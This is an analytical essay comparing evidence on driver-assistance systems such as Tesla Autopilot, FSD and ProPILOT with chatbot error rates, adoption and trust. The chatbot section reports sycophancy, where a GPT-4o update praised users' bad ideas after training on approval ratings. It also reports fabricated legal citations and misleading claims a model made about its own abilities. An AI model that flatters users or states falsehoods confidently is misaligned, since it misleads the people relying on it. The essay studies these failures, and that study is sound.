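Emergency braking roughly halved rear-end crashes. Cars that also had ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer than cars with emergency braking alone (38 for every 51). Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes than cars with neither.

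Cicchino did not attribute these falls to ProPILOT Assist because they were at least as large on roads where drivers had little reason to use it. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than those with emergency braking alone on motorways and similar roads, and 43 per cent fewer on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. At such speeds, the lane centring works only if the car is following another vehicle. If drivers used the system for a tenth of their miles on these slower roads, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, it could prevent at most a tenth of the crashes there. Most of the 43 per cent would then have to come from other differences between the cars or their owners.

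One such difference is headlights, which were poor on Rogues of those years unless the buyer paid for a premium package. Cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. On motorways, lane-departure crashes were 25 per cent lower for the ProPILOT cars overall but 43 per cent lower in the dark. Headlights are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because in other IIHS research lights rated "acceptable" reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 per cent. People who pay for extra equipment may also drive differently.

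For BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane departures, because the cars with partial automation also had more advanced emergency braking. She found no significant benefit.

These results do not show that partial automation is useless. If a system prevented 30 per cent of crashes while it was on, but drivers used it for a tenth of their miles, total crashes would fall by only 3 per cent. A study of this kind could easily miss a change that small, whether a decrease or an increase. The cars were also five to eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may be better. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, nevertheless compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. That seems fair given what buyers could know, because anyone who bought it for safety had no good evidence that it would help.

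### The 40 per cent that came from missing miles

Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S on Autopilot hit an articulated lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver, who had not braked or steered. NHTSA calculated that he should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. At 74 miles an hour, the speed he had set less than two minutes before the crash, a car travels about 230 metres in that time. The emergency brakes did not activate either. Tesla's camera system relied on a large collection of images of the backs of vehicles, and none of the dozen carmakers that NHTSA asked had designed its emergency brakes to stop for crossing traffic.

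NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, mainly because Autopilot required the driver's full attention, as Tesla told drivers in the manual and on the screen. But it also noted that the car judged attention mainly by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and that drivers could switch on Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-centring feature, on any road, including those where Tesla told them not to.

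The report also stated that crashes had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the figure the same day, and Fortune (2017) reported that the regulator's data supported his view that Autopilot was preventing accidents. NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind the figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm in Maryland, sued for the data and received them in November 2018. Its reanalysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), explains what was wrong with the figure.

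NHTSA counted 86 crashes in which airbags deployed in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. The rate fell by 39 per cent, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But Tesla had not supplied the mileage at which each car received Autosteer, only the last reading before the installation and the next reading after it. For 8,881 cars, the two readings differed, and NHTSA left out all the miles in between.

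An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every car in a fleet has mileage readings at 1,000 and 9,000 miles, receives Autosteer at 5,000, and has a final reading at 19,000. Each car drove 5,000 miles before Autosteer and 14,000 after it, but leaving out the gap between the first two readings gives 1,000 miles before and 10,000 after. If the crash rate never changed, the calculated rate would be five times too high before Autosteer but only 1.4 times too high after it, so a feature with no effect would seem to have cut crashes by 72 per cent.

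For 5,714 cars, 13 per cent of the total, the two readings matched, so the mileage at installation was known. In those cars, the crash rate rose by 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer causes crashes. The cars were a small and perhaps unusual group, and Quality Control Systems Corp. was surprised that its model linked more miles with a lower chance of a crash. The miles also included all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. The reanalysis leaves the true effect unknown, but the 40 per cent figure, which had been the official evidence for Autopilot's safety for two years, has no support.

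Insurance records offered a little support for Tesla. A 2018 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 per cent fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the insured car, among Model S cars with Autopilot enabled. It found no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### From no defect to a recall of two million cars

The first investigation covered 43,781 cars. By the time Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, the number was 2,031,220, about 46 times as many.

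In 2020 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal accident investigator, criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2018, and accused NHTSA of "scant oversight". NHTSA later opened a new investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles. Carrier Management (2022) reported that in most of the crashes under review, drivers seemed to have obeyed the car's alerts, which suggests that a driver could meet Tesla's test of attention and still hit a stopped vehicle.

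NHTSA later examined 956 crashes and found recurring patterns in 467 of them, according to InsideEVs. In one group, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In another, the car left the road where tyres had little grip. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that steered well enough to encourage confidence. These crash counts show how people misused Autopilot, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of miles driven on it.

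Tesla admitted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update, which Tesla had installed in 2,007,492 cars, 99 per cent of those recalled, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear that the update worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, and PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes in cars with the update. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began.

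### Full Self-Driving under investigation

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's more ambitious features, including one that lets owners move a parked car with a phone.

| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Reported failures | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | About 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 death | Upgraded in March 2026; letter to Tesla in July 2026 |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | About 2.9 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries | Request for Tesla's records in December 2025 |
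| Moving a parked car by phone | Early 2025 | About 2.6 million | About 100 crashes, no injuries | Closed in April 2026 |

Tesla's phone-operated remote driving feature caused mainly minor damage at low speed, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA's inquiry into visibility and FSD is the most advanced. It is now an engineering analysis, the step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

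Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras. Glare, fog and dust can obscure the view of these cameras, and the software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers nine crashes, found that the software either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. One of the crashes, in November 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported it under the regulator's crash-reporting order seven months later, and started work on a better detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

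This kind of failure undermines the principle behind partial automation, which treats the driver as the backup. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA suggested that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. NHTSA also asked for the miles that Teslas have driven each month in each mode, and the cars with an active FSD subscription. Without those miles, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for FSD. NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported too, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

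NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights, sometimes after stopping, and cars that moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there. In January 2026 the company asked for more time to search its records for similar cases, explaining that 8,313 records still needed checking by hand (NHTSA, 2026).

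Between 2016 and June 2026, NHTSA opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes with suspected use of driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The system is not always at fault. In July, investigators found that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD), as Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. In the visibility inquiry, NHTSA includes any crash in which FSD was on at some point in the last 15 seconds, so a count of "engaged" crashes can include cases like this one.

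Outsiders often cannot tell the cases apart. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash that killed a man. The public record shows that driver assistance was on, but the details are blacked out. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more, also with redacted records.

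### What Tesla's own figures leave out

Tesla has long published a quarterly comparison of miles between crashes with Autopilot on and off, and the comparison favours Autopilot. But a 2022 article on techyes points out that the company doesn't say where most of the driving takes place. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

Suppose, for illustration, that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads, and that Autopilot has no effect on either rate. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot will have 1.2 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.4. Autopilot would appear twice as safe as manual driving even though it prevented no crashes. A fair comparison would need the same roads, similar weather, and cars of the same age with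 the same emergency brakes.

Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together. If Autopilot drifts out of its lane and the driver corrects it, there is no crash to record. That is the right way to judge whether people are safer with the system on, but it doesn't show how safe the system would be if the driver stopped watching.

Emergency braking became standard after its benefit was known, but Tesla's steering assistance spread from tens of thousands of cars to millions while its effect on crashes remained unknown. Because deaths are rare, some use had to come before evidence of its effect on them. Airbag crashes are much more common, and the cars in the 2017 analysis had driven a total of about 300 million miles. Those miles could have been enough to detect a large effect on airbag crashes, with a record of when each driver had Autosteer on and on what kind of road.

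### A month with the system

Partial automation relies on drivers to keep watching the system even though they seldom have to intervene. The cockpit experiments tested this kind of vigilance in the laboratory, and field studies have since followed drivers on real roads for a month.

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist to ten volunteers for four weeks and filmed them. At first the drivers were about as attentive with the system as without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that by the end of the month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. After the researchers found errors in their video coding and recoded all the footage, that figure rose to more than three times, and drivers were 17 times as likely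 to take both hands off the wheel as they had been at the start. Multiples that large usually mean the behaviour was rare to begin with, and ten people are a small sample.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same method to 29 drivers in three groups, each with a different version of the software. In the first two groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group had newer attention reminders, and the researchers had chosen people who drove a lot on motorways. These drivers were distracted from the start, for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system, and did not become more so over time. The researchers suspect that people who drive mainly where the system works well learn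 to look away sooner, but they could not separate this effect from that of the software.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car checked for attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message, then added louder and more urgent alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

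Over some 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Video showed drivers looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often around each alert. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before a warning escalated. Someone looking only at company statistics could mistake the fall in escalations for better behaviour.

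The effect on crashes is uncertain. Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had named disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash with partial automation that they had examined. Such investigations do not cover trips on which distracted drivers came to no harm. If partial automation became very dangerous after drivers had a month to get used to it, the Nissan and BMW records might have shown a rise in crashes. They did not, although a moderate rise could go undetected if drivers used the system only occasionally.

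### Names, adverts and beliefs

Some drivers seem to think they don't need to pay attention. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, about 200 for each. Some 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. With samples of this size, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the gap between either of them and ProPILOT Assist is far larger.

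Design accounts for some of the difference, since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods and the other two do not. The names and adverts also vary. "Autopilot" recalls the system that flies an airliner, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help for a driver. Television adverts for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners differed too. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, and most Super Cruise owners were over 50, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of marketing.

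NHTSA was slow to treat marketing as part of its job. In a 2017 footnote, it acknowledged that other jurisdictions had raised concerns about the name Autopilot but said the issue was outside the scope of its investigation. In a July 2026 letter on FSD, the agency listed 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether they implied more automation than the cars had, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技.

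### When experience made trust more accurate

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, found that a short drive could correct people's expectations. The participants were 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, none of whom had been in a Level 2 car before. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a city street and a rural road, in Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo cars. Before the drive, right after it and two weeks later, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without their help.

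Trust in the car's ability to hold its lane and distance in ordinary motorway traffic, which all the cars could do, rose from 4.21 to 4.62. Trust on motorway bends fell from 3.63 to 2.81, and most drivers had felt the car stray out of its lane on a tight bend. Trust also fell for heavy rain, a deer on the road and a lane that ended. The cars handled these situations badly or not at all, though not every participant had met them on the drive. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had become more specific.

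The month-long trials seem to show the opposite, but the conditions were different. In the Dutch study, an expert sat in the passenger seat, explained how the car worked and prompted the driver to use its features. The route covered three kinds of road, and the cars visibly failed on bends. The American volunteers were on their own and used the systems mainly on motorways, where they met few failures to learn from. The Dutch study also measured trust with a questionnaire, while the Volvo and Tesla researchers filmed what people did. A driver may know that the car can't cope with a deer and still read a message on an empty motorway.

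### Could better monitoring close the gap?

One argument for stronger monitoring is that the alerts in the Tesla trial changed behaviour very effectively. Drivers learned to nudge the wheel, because that was what the car measured. A car that used a camera to check where drivers were looking, and locked out those who kept looking away, might train them to watch the road instead. Super Cruise already uses a driver-facing camera, and Tesla added camera monitoring to Autopilot in 2021.

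Drivers would probably accept it. In the IIHS survey, the vast majority of those who had received reminders found them helpful and said they felt safer with them, though some also found them annoying. After the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents thought these would make them feel safer too. About 40 per cent of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, although some may have confused a brief pause with a lockout.

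But Super Cruise, which tracked drivers' eyes with a camera, had the highest share of users who were happy to treat the car as self-driving. A camera may keep people's eyes on the road without correcting what they believe about the car, and they may look ahead while thinking about something else. None of these studies compared crashes with and without strict monitoring, so its effect on safety is unproven, as is that of the driver assistance systems themselves.

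Some failures would also leave an attentive driver too little time to respond. NHTSA is examining cases in which FSD changed into an oncoming lane with little notice, including whether the driver had time to respond. Watching the road helps a driver catch such a mistake, but how much it helps depends on how many seconds the driver has to react.

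## Chatbots: rising use and falling stated trust

Chatbots have spread faster than any other system in this comparison, even though a false answer is harder to notice than a car drifting out of its lane. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million weekly users within a year, when its mistakes were frequent and well publicised. Its answers have become far more accurate since then, but Americans' trust in the companies that make chatbots has been falling since late 2025.

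### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. It sometimes states falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a true answer with judging whether a proposed answer is true. Any model that can write can also judge, because we can check how probable the model makes the proposed answer. A model that judges badly must therefore write falsehoods too. For a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, they prove that

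error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of true answers, and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far off the model's probabilities are and tends to be small after the first stage of training. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so V/E is tiny. A model that misjudges a tenth of proposed birthdays will therefore give a wrong birthday at least about a fifth of the time.

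Models stop misspelling words once they have seen enough text, because spelling follows patterns, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. They asked one leading model for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

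Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to rank models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows the effect with two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The newer model got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by right answers puts the older model first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

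Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. To reward answers only from models that are more than 90 per cent sure, a test would deduct nine points for each wrong answer.

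Human ratings are another cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that people who rate answers during training prefer the ones that agree with them, so training can favour agreement over truth. It also cites a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible question. The proof doesn't show how often models fail on the questions people actually ask, and a model can always decline to answer.

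### One family of models, several error rates

In 2025 a curious user could have found at least four error rates for GPT-5, the family of models that OpenAI released that August.

| Task | Version | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document supplied with the request | GPT-5 | 1.4% |
| Everyday ChatGPT conversations, with web search | GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.8% of answers had a major error |
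| Everyday ChatGPT conversations, with web search | GPT-5 without it | 11.6% of answers had a major error |
| Hard factual questions, without web search | A smaller GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% |

The first figure comes from Vectara, a company that ranks models on this task, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. GPT-4o, the previous default model in ChatGPT, scored 1.49 per cent, so the two models were almost equal on this test. But in everyday conversations, OpenAI found a major error in 20.6 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, nearly twice the rate of its direct replacement and more than four times the rate of the version with extended reasoning.

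Newspaper readers were more likely to see the last figure, the 26 per cent in OpenAI's table, which seems to be the basis for the Tom's Guide headline *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times*. The questions in that test were deliberately hard. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* treats "not attempted" as a separate result from "incorrect", and the model had declined to answer more than half of the questions. Someone who took the headline literally would have thought ChatGPT was wrong two to five times as often as it was in everyday use.

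Newer models were also sometimes worse. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini gave false answers to 48 per cent of the questions on PersonQA, a test about people, three times the rate of the earlier o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. Later that year, AIgazine reported major errors in 7.3 per cent of GPT-5's answers, 8.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's and 5.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5's rate had been 4.8 per cent in August, probably because the test questions were different, so these percentages are only comparable within one test.

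### From 100 million weekly users to 1.2 billion

OpenAI's total for September 2026 may include people who use its other products, but surveys show the same steep rise. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) tracked weekly use of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in six countries. The latest figure comes from *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), a summary of the 2026 edition by Felix Simon, who works on the survey. The American figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults.

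| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | 100 million (November) | 300 million (December) | Over 800 million (October) | 1.2 billion (September) |
| Weekly use of generative AI, six countries | – | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| American adults, ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| American adults, any chatbot | – | 33% | – | 49% |

Pew changed its question between the surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and in 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the first question and probably no to the second. American use therefore probably grew by more than the table's 16 points from August 2024 to February 2026.

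About a quarter of American adults now use a chatbot every day. Some 42 per cent use one to search for information, and 38 per cent of employed adults use one for tasks at work, where their employer may have decided that they should. Others come across AI without looking for it. Simon reports that 57 per cent of people saw AI-written answers in search results in the past week, more than the 51 per cent who used a chatbot or similar tool.

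Most people who don't use chatbots are uninterested in them, rather than waiting for better evidence. In a Pew survey, 60 per cent of American non-users said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

### What users could have known

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT launched, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The questions were difficult ones about myths and superstitions, and the models are now obsolete, but the results gave early ChatGPT users good reason to be careful. In its launch announcement, OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible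 but incorrect answers.

The warning became famous through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In early 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and his firm filed a brief citing several court decisions that did not exist. ChatGPT had told him the cases were real when he asked. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Five months later ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

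In 2024 researchers at Stanford University reported asking several models specific questions about real federal cases. GPT-4, the best of them, gave false answers 58 per cent of the time, and Llama 2, a free model from Meta, did so 88 per cent of the time. Few people ask chatbots questions like these, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, but they were far too high for legal research.

These failures were too common to justify releasing the product before measuring them. Using the formula that gives 8.8 billion miles for driverless cars, researchers could measure a 20 per cent error rate to within a fifth of its value by grading fewer than 400 answers, and a 5 per cent rate by grading about 1,800. Choosing a fair sample is harder, since only the company knows what its users ask. OpenAI published figures on major errors in everyday conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, nearly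 three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

In a similar check of news answers, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31 per cent of answers. Only 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, so the 45 per cent figure is not the share of answers that were false. Misattribution is still a serious fault, because a reader who wants to check the answer will look in the wrong place.

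The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June, and OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT by the time they published. This happens often with chatbots because a careful study takes longer than the interval between new models. Lenders can keep using old evidence about a credit-scoring formula because it stays the same for years, but a chatbot user in late 2025 had good evidence mainly about the previous spring's chatbots.

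### Accuracy in 2026

Models have improved a great deal. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues found that leading models couldn't reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The default version of ChatGPT in the middle of that year made a major error in about one answer in five, and its replacement in August did so in about one in nine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in May 2026, made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial questions, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

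The gains matter a great deal to someone who uses a chatbot all day. If a person asks ten questions a day and errors are independent, a major error in 20.6 per cent of answers means a 90 per cent chance of at least one that day. At 4.8 per cent, the chance falls to 39 per cent, which still means a major error every two or three days.

Everyday error rates for the newest models are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on conversations that users had reported for factual mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because earlier models had already gone wrong in them. The test therefore doesn't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

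OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, down from 12.2 per cent for Sol. The rate seems to measure misleading claims the model makes about its own abilities, such as what tools it can use, but a reader could easily take it for a general error rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the figure on the page changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back within about a day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions.

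### Trusting the answer and distrusting the company

In the 2026 survey that Simon describes, 75 per cent of people who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76 per cent of those who had asked for advice and 72 per cent of those who had asked for news. Everyday answers have become accurate enough that trusting most of them is reasonable. The similarity of the three figures is more worrying. The risks of error in factual questions, advice and news are quite different, and trust that tracked them closely would probably vary more. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has low specificity. The comparison is rough, because different people answered about each use and the survey didn't test what they had asked.

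They also use chatbots more for speed and ease than out of trust. When asked why they use AI, 64 per cent chose faster and easier answers, while 21 per cent said the information was more reliable than they could get elsewhere. If acceptance followed reliability, we would expect more people to cite reliability.

The wider public is much more sceptical. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44 per cent among users and 17 per cent among non-users. These figures average 20 per cent only if users made up about a tenth of the sample, which suggests that "users" means people who get news from chatbots. Users probably trust chatbots more because people who trust them are more likely to try them, and because people who try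 them may find that they work well.

Some users also notice mistakes and keep using chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15 per cent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Of those who ever got news this way, 57 per cent said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. From the laboratory experiments on trust, we would expect some of them to stop. Those who continued perhaps did not mind an occasional mistake in a quick summary, or thought other news sources were no better.

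To measure trust in the makers of chatbots, the polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing", and subtracts the share who distrust it from the share who trust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages this net trust over ten brands. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The share of adults who used chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. Trust in AI in general, measured by a separate question, declined more sharply. The share of Americans who don't trust it at all rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026.

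Errors are unlikely to explain the fall in trust, since accuracy was improving at the time. Laughlin points to news of lay-offs that companies blamed on AI, incidents involving mental health and privacy, and the spread of faked images and video. The fall was fairly small, and net trust in April 2026 was still higher than at the start of 2025. On average, 58 per cent of respondents had no opinion about a given brand.

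Net trust in ChatGPT rose over the year to April 2026 in most countries Morning Consult tracks, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. It was 72.5 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. People in all three countries use much the same product, so differences in accuracy can explain very little of the gap.

Pew's questions about companies and society also drew pessimistic answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Some 40 per cent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected it to help. Adults under 30, who are among the heaviest users, were more pessimistic than older adults. A young office worker can consistently ask ChatGPT for a formula and worry about losing her job to it, because neither the question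 nor the worry depends on whether the formula is right.

### The model that users wanted back

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT now praised almost anything they wrote, including obviously bad ideas. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had released the update because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was off. People's immediate approval had helped make the model worse, as one would expect from the research on human ratings.

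On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. GPT-5 made major errors a little over half as often as GPT-4o in everyday conversations, but many users protested the change online. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some said they had lost a friend or a creative partner. Within about a week OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

This is good evidence of attachment, but the switch wasn't a clean test. A fault on launch day sent many questions to a weaker version of GPT-5, and Altman admitted that the fault made the model seem much less capable. Some subscribers had built their working habits around GPT-4o and had no warning of its removal. Factual errors matter little to someone who wants help with a short story. The protesters chose to speak up, so nobody knows what share of users they represented.

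OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That would be at most about 800,000 of some 800 million weekly users. But the figure understates how many would have chosen GPT-4o, because the great majority of users were on the free plan, which did not offer it. Most people seem to have accepted a new default model, while a small group cared more about a familiar manner than about fewer mistakes.

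### Which answers people check

People should check chatbots' answers less often as the models improve. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and always catches an error. If one answer in five is wrong, checking saves time on average when a mistake would waste more than 25 minutes. If one in 20 is wrong, it saves time only when a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. So a fall in checking doesn't prove that users are careless.

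In much everyday chatbot use, errors are easy to spot or do little harm. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published a study of ChatGPT conversations, which found that about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied. The user can usually see at once whether such an edit is good. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users, or a quarter of American adults, said they used one for fun, where a wrong answer rarely does much harm.

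Users can only make this calculation if they know roughly how likely an error is and how serious it would be. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. The first figure probably includes many people who skipped the check only occasionally or on trivial tasks. The second is stronger evidence of a problem, because an error that reaches finished work has usually got past the point where it was easy to check.

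Source links make checking easier, but readers often skip them. In 27 countries, the Reuters Institute found that 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source. These rounded figures suggest that somewhat under half of users click through regularly. Those who do are more likely than search engine users to say they want to verify the news, which suggests that a fair number of chatbot users treat the answers with caution.

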